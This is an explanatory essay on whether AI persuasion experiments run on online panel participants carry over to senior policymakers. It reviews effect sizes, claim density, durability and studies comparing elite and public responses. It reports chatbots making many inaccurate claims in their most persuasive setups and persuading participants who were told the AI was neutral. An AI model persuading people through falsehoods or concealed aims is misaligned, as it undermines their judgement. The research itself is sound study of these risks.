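# Do AI Persuasion Results from the Public Carry Over to Expert Policymakers?

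## The question, and what it means for a result to transfer

AI persuasion is the use of conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, to change what people believe, favour or choose. Researchers measure it mostly in online experiments. A participant rates a political statement, has a short text conversation with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rates it again. The participants are lay subjects, members of the public who mostly sign up through paid online panels. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 persuadees, the people whose minds a persuader tries to change. Three followed this pattern, and the fourth measured how much persuadees gave to a charity after the conversation. All the persuadees came from one panel, Prolific, and earned about £12 an hour.

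Much of the worry about AI advisers concerns policymakers, a far smaller group than the public. They are the politicians, senior civil servants, diplomats and military commanders, and their close staff, who make or directly shape public decisions. A chatbot that persuades a defence minister may change a military deployment, a much larger effect than changing one vote among millions. No published randomised experiment appears to have tested a persuasive chatbot on serving senior policymakers, so predictions about how they would respond have to rely on experiments on other people.

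Some policymakers already consult chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a "second opinion", such as on what others had done about a problem (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). In October of that year, Major General William Taylor, acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately". He was describing personal decisions that affect his organisation's readiness, not combat orders (DefenseScoop, *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*). A year later, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted answers from Google's Gemini to defend his decision to have the heads of two investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians then put their own questions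 to Gemini and published answers that favoured their side (The Korea Times, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law.

Policymakers vary widely in how they use chatbots. The UK's AI minister and its Technology Secretary had used no chatbot for ministerial business since taking up their posts in September 2025, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). But a minister who never opens a chatbot may still read its output. Dunn's *The silent coup* (2026), which relies mostly on interviews with unnamed insiders, reports that language models summarise ministers' briefings in Westminster. US Senate staff have three chat tools at no cost to their offices, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reports 1.7 million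 users of the Pentagon's AI platform in a workforce of about 3 million. These reports establish access and use, but none measures whether any of these conversations changed a policymaker's mind.

### Expert persuaders and expert persuadees

The "expert humans" in the title of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper are the persuaders, so the paper doesn't answer the question of whether results from the public carry over to expert policymakers. These experts include 56 competitive debaters, who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The debaters, the canvassers and the AI all talked to lay participants recruited through Prolific, and the AI was more persuasive.

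An expert persuadee is someone the AI tries to persuade who knows the subject well or has long experience deciding such matters. Researchers have rarely tested AI persuasion on such people. If an AI beats a debating champion at persuading Prolific participants, that result doesn't provide an estimate of how far the AI would shift a health minister's views on health policy.

Tests of an AI's own expertise do not show whether it can persuade experts. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how faculty gave four commercial chatbots the oral examination that the college's senior officers sit. All four passed. The eight examiners graded the answers, but the study did not measure whether any answer changed an examiner's view of strategy, which we would need to know to judge how a chatbot might influence a general who uses it.

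### Persuasion, advice and manipulation

Persuasion is changing someone's belief, attitude or choice through communication, without force or payment. The persuader argues for a particular side. In their attitude experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten UK policy stances beforehand and instructed the AI to win each participant over to one of them, mainly by supplying information.

Advice-taking starts when a person asks a question. She then decides how much weight to give the answer, and the adviser need not care what she decides. Senator Tommy Tuberville's use of ChatGPT looks like this. He asks it about Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health-insurance programmes, while he drives across Alabama. The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT* quotes him comparing this to talking with an expert, though one who may not be entirely correct. As far as the article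 reports, nobody had instructed the chatbot to change his mind.

The distinction is hard to draw in practice, because an AI's answer can favour one side even when no one has told it to. The user's own wording may cause this. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that one of President Lee's opponents accused him of framing his question to Gemini to get a favourable reply. If she was right, Gemini did not persuade Lee, because he already held the view and was looking for support.

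A persuader manipulates someone when he bypasses their judgement instead of engaging it, for example by hiding whom he works for, stating what he knows to be false, or playing on a fear unrelated to the issue. Definitions vary in borderline cases. Persuasion in the broad sense above includes both fair and unfair means, and so do the experiments, which mainly measure how much people's views changed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about equally, so a large effect in such a study doesn't show that people had good reasons to change their minds. This matters particularly for officials, since a minister who changes her mind because a chatbot has shown her a real flaw in a bill has done her job.

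### What a randomised experiment measures

Anecdotes about people changing their minds are common but hard to interpret. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a wargame at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which a language model judged the outcome of each turn. In one turn, the model ruled that a friendly battalion of three companies pinned down an enemy force of more than five companies and kept 75% of its own combat power. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's explanation cited the air and artillery support in the scenario. When the staff reran the turn with weaker support, friendly strength fell to between 55% and 70%, and they concluded that the original result had been sound.

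The officers may well have been right. But the account comes from people who took part in the project, and no second group of officers played the same turn without the model's explanation. The reruns alone, or a second look at the available support, might have convinced them.

An experiment supplies the second group by randomly assigning people to either the treatment (here, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot) or the control, which serves as the baseline. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If their ratings differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the treatment caused the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the control group a chatbot conversation, on a neutral, non-political topic. Comparing the two groups therefore removes any change that comes merely from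 chatting to a machine and answering the same questions twice.

The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. Researchers usually state it in percentage points, meaning points on a scale from 0 to 100. If average agreement ends at 62 in the treated group and 50 in the control group, the effect is 12 points. Everyone could have moved 12 points, or half the people could have moved 24 while the other half didn't move.

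A moderator is a characteristic that the size of an effect varies with, and knowledge of the issue may be one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among persuadees who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But a moderator may not cause the difference, because researchers assign the conversation at random and cannot assign characteristics such as knowledge. People who know more about an issue may also have more schooling or firmer opinions, and either could be the real reason.

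Random assignment makes the groups inside a study alike. It does nothing to make the people in the study resemble anyone outside it.

### Four ways a study can differ from its target

A result transfers if it holds in another population and setting. To judge whether it does, we first have to specify the target. "Would a chatbot that argues for a procurement contract change a defence minister's decision on it?" is specific enough to compare with an experiment, whereas "Would this work on policymakers?" is too vague. The comparison has four parts: people, treatment, outcome and setting.

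The most obvious difference is between the people in the experiments and policymakers. The participants volunteered, for pay, to discuss politics with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would not opt in may respond differently. A difference between populations matters only if it changes the effect. If ministers are older than Prolific participants but age doesn't affect how far a chatbot shifts someone's views, the age gap can be ignored. The traits that make results less likely to transfer are those that affect both who ends up in the sample and how far their views shift. Willingness to listen to a stranger's argument is plausibly one such trait.

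Treatments also differ. The policy conversations in these experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell the people being persuaded whether a human or an AI was writing. An official who opens ChatGPT knows what it is, chooses the question, may stop after one reply, and may come back every day for a year. Another official may read only an aide's summary of the conversation. Treatment can vary even within a single product, because chatbots can give different responses to identical questions, as Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, two researchers whom The Korea Times cites, point out.

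The outcomes also differ. The experiments mostly record a rating given minutes after the conversation, but what matters in government is a vote, a signature or an order, often months later. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour in one experiment by letting the people being persuaded give away part of a £1 bonus, a choice they call low-stakes. They also asked these people again after several months, by which time most of the effect on attitudes had gone.

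Setting means the circumstances in which the persuasion takes place. A Prolific participant answers alone at a screen and bears no consequence for changing her mind. A minister has lawyers, a party line, a public record of her past statements, and advisers who will contradict the chatbot. Some of these might make her harder to persuade, but other conditions, such as a shortage of time, might make her easier to persuade. An experiment whose participants face none of these conditions cannot show which effect is stronger.

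### Direction and size

A result can transfer in direction alone, in both direction and size, or not at all. It transfers in direction if the chatbot would push officials the same way it pushed the participants, and in size if it would also move them by the same number of points. A security service deciding whether to warn ministers about chatbots may need only the direction, but a ministry weighing a ban against the working hours that would be lost needs the size.

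Claims about direction require weaker assumptions. Suppose that chatbots move people towards the side they argue for in every group tested, on every topic, with several models and in several countries. If officials' response lies between the weakest and the strongest in those tests, then officials move that way too. A sceptic could question that condition, because officials who ignore the chatbot altogether, or who harden against it, would fall outside the range. Hackenburg and colleagues found a statistically significant lead for AI over human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups, which is good evidence that the lead is not limited to one type of participant. But the subgroups, which they defined by demographic, political and psychological traits, all came from the same online panel.

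### Reweighting, and the missing ministers

For size there is a standard calculation. Divide people into types, estimate the effect for each type in the experiment, and average the results again using the target population's mix of types:

$$\text{effect in the target} = \sum_{k} \left(\text{effect for type } k\right) \times \left(\text{share of type } k \text{ in the target}\right)$$

An invented example has two types. A chatbot moves people of low knowledge by 14 points and people of high knowledge by 10.

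| Group | Low knowledge (moves 14) | High knowledge (moves 10) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online sample | 70% | 30% | 12.8 |
| Officials | 5% | 95% | 10.2 |

For the online sample, the sum is 0.70 × 14 + 0.30 × 10 = 9.8 + 3.0 = 12.8. For the officials, it is 0.05 × 14 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.7 + 9.5 = 10.2. The officials' greater knowledge reduces the effect by about a fifth.

The estimate for officials is also less certain than the one for the sample, because in an experiment with 1,000 people, 95% of the weight falls on the 300 with high knowledge. The formula produces a weighted average, so its answer must lie between 10 and 14 for any mix of types, even if officials are immune and the true effect is zero.

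The formula holds only if a person of a given type responds in the same way in both populations. Here, a well-informed minister and a well-informed Prolific participant must both move 10 points. Suppose instead that holding office reduces the effect by 6 points for every official, perhaps because ministers have defended their positions in public and would suffer politically for reversing them. The true effect on officials is then 4.2 points. If office instead adds 3 points, because ministers have less time to check what they read, the true effect is 13.2. The online experiment produces the same data in both cases, 14 and 10 with an average of 12.8, and the formula gives 10.2.

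The online sample contains no ministers, so researchers cannot solve the problem by adjusting for office as one more characteristic. If they divided people into four types, by low or high knowledge and by whether they hold office, the two types in office would be empty, and everyone in the target population belongs to one of those two. A larger sample from the same panel would not fill them, and neither would better measurement of knowledge, education or ideology. Researchers can adjust for a characteristic only if it varies within their study; otherwise they have to assume its effect or collect data where it does vary.

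Testing whether a result transfers to policymakers requires an elite sample, meaning one made up of current or former officeholders. The most direct comparison is a paired experiment, which runs the same test on an elite sample and a sample of the public. Former officials are easier to recruit than serving ones, but they are only a partial substitute. A retired ambassador has the experience of office but no longer faces its pressures, so her response is a good guide to a serving ambassador's only if experience, rather than pressure, is what changes the effect.

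## What the experiments with online participants found

Most of the evidence from online participants comes from four papers. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led three of them with overlapping teams: the comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, a larger study of what makes a chatbot persuasive, and a study of political actions such as signing petitions. A separate team wrote the fourth, on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland.

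### One experiment, step by step

In the comparison with human persuaders, a persuadee logs in to a chat website during a four-hour window when the human persuaders are also online. She reads one of the ten UK policy stances and answers three questions about it, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Her rating is the average of her answers.

Software then randomly assigns the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control chat on a neutral topic. She and her partner take strict turns. She can leave after the second turn, and the conversation ends after at most ten. The median policy conversation had six turns. Afterwards, she answers the same three questions again and rates her partner on seven qualities, such as the strength of the arguments.

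Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not pass off a chatbot's text as their own. They also prevented the persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. They acknowledge that such restrictions may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers.

To calculate the treatment effect, they fitted an equation of this form:

$$\text{rating after} = a + b \times \text{rating before} + \text{issue} + \text{group} + c \times \text{earlier conversations} + \text{persuader} + \text{persuadee} + \text{error}$$

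The "group" term is the treatment effect. The equation includes the earlier rating because someone who starts at 80 will probably finish high whoever she talks to, and accounting for this makes the estimate more precise. Many persuadees came back for further sessions on other issues, so 6,923 people produced 18,978 conversations. The equation accounts for these repeat sessions with terms for earlier conversations and for the individual persuadee. The team also preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, so they had less freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

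### How the AI compared with human persuaders

In the first two experiments, the AI moved persuadees 13.9 points further towards the assigned stance than the control chat did. The human persuaders included ordinary Prolific participants, 87 people selected through a four-round online persuasion tournament, the competitive debaters and the fundraising canvassers. The AI outperformed every group, and no individual persuader did better than the AI's average.

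In the first experiment, the debaters moved persuadees 6.0 points less than the AI did. They had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised on about five real persuadees each and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers, who earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare, moved persuadees by 6.9 points in the third experiment, compared with 12.8 for the AI.

In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was again 6.0 points. This suggests that the humans did not lose because they relied on facts, where a machine has the advantage, and neglected these other approaches.

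For the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation to the charity achieves. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more of their £1 bonus on average than the control group, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

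### Claim density

The AI wrote much longer messages than the human debaters and sent them almost instantly. To test whether this explained its lead, the researchers added a constrained AI to the second experiment, limited to roughly the debaters' message length and response time. They also gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

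| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Effect compared with the unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | (baseline) |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |

At human length and speed, then, the AI was level with the coached debaters.

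Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer distinguish the AI's lead over humans from zero.

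The persuadees' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. The limits on length and speed lowered the AI's scores by about 12 points each for argument strength and for how much people felt they had learned, but by only 6 or 7 points for enjoyment and for feeling understood.

This evidence is good but partly correlational. The 89% describes differences between 13 group averages, so it doesn't explain why one persuadee changed their views and another didn't. The researchers also imposed the limits on length and speed together, and did not vary the number of claims on its own. When they included the numbers of claims and words in the same model, the number of claims was the better predictor, which makes it less likely that length alone was responsible.

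The experiments don't show why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If either of the first two explanations is right, an official who has already heard most of the facts should be persuaded less, but the third could apply to her as much as to anyone.

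### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

A year earlier, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) had compared 19 language models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 UK adults. The most advanced models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, so the exact figures apply to the models available in spring 2025.

The team gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The plainest, "Be as persuasive as you can", produced an effect of 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two techniques that persuasion researchers had thought promising did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening without judgement and exchanging personal experiences. Hackenburg and colleagues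 caution that these techniques may still work well for human persuaders, since people may find an AI less empathetic.

Personalisation added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. The models received each participant's starting rating and their explanation of it, and some versions also used nine personal facts, such as age, ideology and party. A lobbyist could compile far more about a minister from speeches, interviews and votes, so the small gain in these experiments doesn't rule out a larger one for ministers.

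Conversation made more difference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or customised messages over a generic one in two American studies. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, so their estimate of the gap is more precise. Even in their results, the written message alone achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, which is relevant to officials who read AI-written text but never chat with an AI.

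The largest differences between advanced models came from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after its initial training on a large body of text. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. By comparison, the researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points.

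The researchers also built a system to make chatbots more persuasive. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of open-source models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3, but that of commercial models by only 0.6. With it, a small open-source model was at least as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o. An organisation that wanted to influence officials would therefore not need access to a leading company's best model.

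### The trade-off with accuracy

An automated fact-checker, which the team validated against professional human checkers, rated 81% of the AI's claims across all the *Levers* conversations as accurate. Accuracy was lower in the most persuasive setups. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly.

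Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what a chatbot would achieve if someone combined the best model, instructions, personalisation and training:

| | Average arrangement | Most persuasive arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on those who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

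The study offers little evidence that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more informative analysis found that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than a cause of persuasion.

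If so, a chatbot can be persuasive without being inaccurate. The later comparison with debaters supports this, since some of its AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate. The people being persuaded could barely tell the difference, as the share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A minister may be better protected if she asks her staff to check a figure before she uses it.

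### Elections in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on a harder target, people's choice between candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, participants each named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained their view. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and could search the web for facts. The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed only afterwards that it had been instructed to persuade them. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

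These experiments compared two chatbots that argued for opposite sides, so the gap between the groups is the sum of both chatbots' effects. If both effects were equally strong, each chatbot moved its participants by half the gap. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with the 13.9 points above, which Hackenburg's team measured against a neutral chat.

| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (0 to 100) | Gap when the AI avoided facts |
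|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The last column is some of the best evidence that information drives these effects. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned some chatbots to argue without facts and evidence, and those chatbots had less than half as much influence on candidate preference as the others.

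The effects also varied greatly with the subject. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the gap was 22.7 points among people who did not start with extreme views, about eight times the gap in the US presidential experiment. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, while few had thought much about psychedelics, though the researchers did not test that explanation. If it is correct, officials should be harder to persuade on issues where they have a settled position than on issues new to them.

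In two exploratory analyses by Lin and colleagues, participants in Canada who trusted AI more were persuaded more, and older participants in Poland were persuaded less. Ministers tend to be older than online participants, so the Polish result is a reason to expect smaller effects on them. It is a weak reason, because the researchers looked for moderators after they had the data.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this study and *Levers*, say a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice is less than one percentage point. In the US experiment, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 points higher after a chat with the pro-Harris AI than after a chat with the pro-Trump AI. Vargiu and Nai also note that the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country,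 although all the chatbots had instructions to stick to the truth.

### Changing a mind and prompting an action

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but government depends on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade each participant to support a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

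Versions of the AI that changed attitudes more did not reliably win more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

These correlations are imprecise, though, because they come from so few data points. By the usual approximation, the first is compatible with any true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with an even wider range. The eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes a correlation hard to detect. These results therefore don't show that attitudes and actions are unrelated.

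There is stronger evidence that attitudes and signatures respond to different things. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that people felt they had learned most from also changed attitudes most, with correlations above 0.8. For signatures, the corresponding correlations were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for winning signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for winning signatures, at 23.7 points, let the AI combine all the techniques.

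Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. This suggests a risk that attitude experiments would miss. A chatbot could leave an official's views unchanged but persuade her to act now on something she already favours. But signing a petition takes a minute and commits nobody to anything, and the researchers don't know whether their results would hold for actions that demand more.

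### How long the effects last

The effects fade, though not completely. In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the US election experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, asking persuadees from the first three experiments to rate their issues again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who did so, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

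The team had not preregistered this follow-up, and some persuadees did not return. Correcting for the missing people did not remove the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points. The team argues that people telling researchers what they want to hear can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but it is less certain for the other 11, which may have been real changes of opinion that faded or may partly have been politeness.

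Because the effect fades, its influence on government depends on how soon officials act. A change of view that lasts a week can have little effect on a bill that takes a year to pass, unless further conversations renew it, but an official who signs an order the same afternoon as a conversation does so while the effect is near its peak.

### What the designs hold fixed

Some conditions were the same in all or nearly all of these conversations, so the data can't show how much the results depend on them. One is that participants were paid to take part. Those in *Levers* could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many were interested. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will sustain long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey.

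The conversations were also in writing and between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues say that people may be more or less persuasive in speech or face to face, although they cite research in which video persuaded only slightly better than text. They add that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts, and that experienced negotiators or politicians may do better than the people they tested. These limits matter for ministers, who get much of their advice in person from people they have worked with for years.

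Each conversation dealt with one subject, nobody argued the other side, and participants had at most a small bonus at stake. Vargiu and Nai note that real political life is full of competing messages. A minister also has to weigh a proposal against others that need the same money.

Finally, all the participants had opted in. *Levers* says that its unrepresentative sample does not limit its results much. Weighting the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education hardly changed the results. The paper also cites earlier studies in which online workers and nationally representative samples responded similarly to the same treatments. From this it argues that the ranking of techniques probably carries over to other people, even if the absolute sizes of the effects don't.

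That argument is reasonable for the general public but weaker for officials, because both kinds of sample consist of ordinary citizens. The petition experiments are another reason for caution, because their participants also came from Prolific, yet the ranking changed when the researchers measured signatures instead of opinions.

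## Whether officials and the public respond alike in the same experiments

Political scientists were running the same experiments on officials and on ordinary people before chatbots could hold a political conversation. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer, combines the results of such paired experiments, some of which used an easily recruited group such as students in place of the public. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) count 26 studies and 162 treatments in his data in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*.

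Each paired experiment produces two treatment effects, one for each group, and Kertzer tested whether they differed. If a message moves the public by 12 points and officials by 7, the gap is 5 points. Of the 162 gaps, 39 were statistically significant by the usual test. But even if both groups always responded identically, about one gap in 20, or about eight of the 162, would pass that test by chance. Kertzer therefore applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold when a researcher runs many tests. Nineteen gaps (11.7%) remained significant, and he concluded that effects on elites and on the public did not differ significantly in 88% of cases.

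The lack of a statistically significant gap could mean that officials and the public responded alike, or that the study had too few officials to detect a difference. It is therefore only tentative support for using online participants as a guide to ministers.

### What a finding of no difference can show

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Take an invented study of 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public, with half of each sample in the treatment group and half in the control group. They answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 25 points. The standard error, which measures how much the estimated gap would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study with new people, is then:

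$$25 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{100} + \frac{4}{1000}} \approx 5.2 \text{ points}$$

The true gap must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 14.7 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected. If researchers also collect a prior rating that correlates at 0.8 with the later one, adjusting for it multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

Now suppose that a chatbot moves the public by 12 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and officials by only 6.

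| | Without a prior rating | With a prior rating |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap detectable with 80% power | 14.7 points | 8.8 points |
| Chance of detecting that the chatbot is half as effective on officials | 21% | 48% |
| 95% confidence interval if the estimated gap is zero | −10.3 to 10.3 | −6.2 to 6.2 |

If a chatbot were half as effective on officials as on the public, researchers without the prior rating would miss the difference about four times in five and report that it affected both groups equally. Even an estimated gap of zero would be weak evidence that the groups respond alike, because if the public moved by 12 points, the true effect on officials could still be anything from about 2 to 22 points.

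Recruiting more members of the public would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 officials. With 10,000 members of the public instead of 1,000, the smallest detectable gap would fall only from 14.7 points to 14.1. Correcting for multiple tests makes gaps harder to detect. If Kertzer set the correction at the usual 5% rate, a gap needed a p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) below about 0.006. At that threshold, the smallest detectable gap in the example rises to about 19 points without a prior rating.

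Many of the real studies were no larger than this one. The elite sample had 50 people or fewer in at least a fifth of the comparisons Guntermann and Lenz kept in their analysis. They also cite an estimate that the average political science study has statistical power of 11%.

### Treatments that moved neither group

Guntermann and Lenz, both at the University of California, Berkeley, read all the studies and removed 23 of the 162 treatment effects. They removed some because the original researchers had expected no effect, and others because the outcome wasn't political, such as what participants thought of a questionnaire. They then pooled similar treatments within the same study, which left 90 comparisons.

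| Comparisons | Number | Differed significantly after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 19 (12%) |
| After the exclusions | 139 | 16 (12%) |
| After the exclusions and pooling | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Those with a significant effect on the public | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| Those with a significant effect on elites | 30 | 19 (63%) |

The exclusions did not change the share of comparisons with a significant gap, but pooling doubled it. Pooling makes each estimate more precise and leaves fewer tests to correct for, so real gaps are easier to tell from chance. The increase is what one would expect if low power had been hiding some differences. Guntermann and Lenz still judge that Kertzer's main result holds after both changes, because most comparisons show no significant gap.

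Their more serious objection concerns the last two rows. Only 28 treatments clearly moved the public, and only 30 clearly moved the elites. Guntermann and Lenz count these out of 139, but the notes to their charts imply the pooled 90, so the share for each group is between a fifth and a third. Most treatments therefore had no detectable effect on either group. Participants may not have been paying attention, or the treatments may have been too weak to matter to anyone.

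Such cases don't show whether two groups respond alike. If researchers give a leaflet to ministers and to the public and nobody reads it, the effect is zero in both groups, and we can't tell from that how a minister would respond if she read it. Researchers can check for this by asking participants whether they noticed or understood the treatment, but they reported such a check for only 13 of the comparisons. The groups differed significantly in six of those.

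Some of the differences concerned important subjects. In a study by Steven Rosenzweig, ordinary people thought voters would punish candidates who supported political violence, while elites thought, if anything, that violence might help those candidates. But the table counts differences regardless of their direction. Officials may have responded less than the public, more than the public or in the opposite direction, so the 43% and 63% are not evidence that officials are harder to persuade. Slightly more effects were statistically significant among elites than among the public, even though many of the elite samples were small.

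### How chance inflates the differences

The figures of 43% and 63% are probably too high, because Guntermann and Lenz selected only comparisons with significant estimates. An estimate can be significant because the true effect is large or because chance inflated it. Their selection therefore favours inflated estimates, and chance inflation in one sample doesn't carry over to the other.

The earlier example has 100 officials, 1,000 members of the public and no prior rating. If the treatment moved both groups by exactly 5 points, the officials' estimate would have to reach about 10 points, twice the true effect, to be significant. The officials' significant estimates would average 12.5 points, while the public's estimate would stay close to 5. A researcher who looked only at these cases would see an average gap of more than 7 points where none exists, and about 16% of the gaps would be significant,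 instead of the 5% expected when the groups respond alike.

The distortion is worst when the treatment has no effect. About one study in 20 would still find a significant effect on officials, and the gap with the public would be significant in roughly 70% of those studies. If the researcher chose studies with a significant effect on the public, the gap would be significant in only about 10% of them. Chance moves estimates less in the larger public sample, so the significant ones are less exaggerated.

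This makes 43% the better estimate. Chance can't explain all of the 63%, because 90 treatments with no effect would produce only four or five significant results among elites, and Guntermann and Lenz found 30. The 43% is imprecise because it represents 12 of only 28 cases. If those cases were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%, but some come from the same study, so the range is probably wider.

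Their objection to the treatments that moved nobody doesn't depend on these percentages. When neither group moved significantly, only 7% of the gaps between them were significant, but this is almost inevitable because two effects close to zero can't be far apart.

### Starting views and responses to a treatment

Kertzer also compared the existing opinions of elites and the public, using surveys of American foreign-policy leaders and of the public from 12 years between 1975 and 2018, with 26,220 respondents in all. For each year, he calculated the correlation between the two groups' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that elite support rose in constant proportion with public support across the questions.

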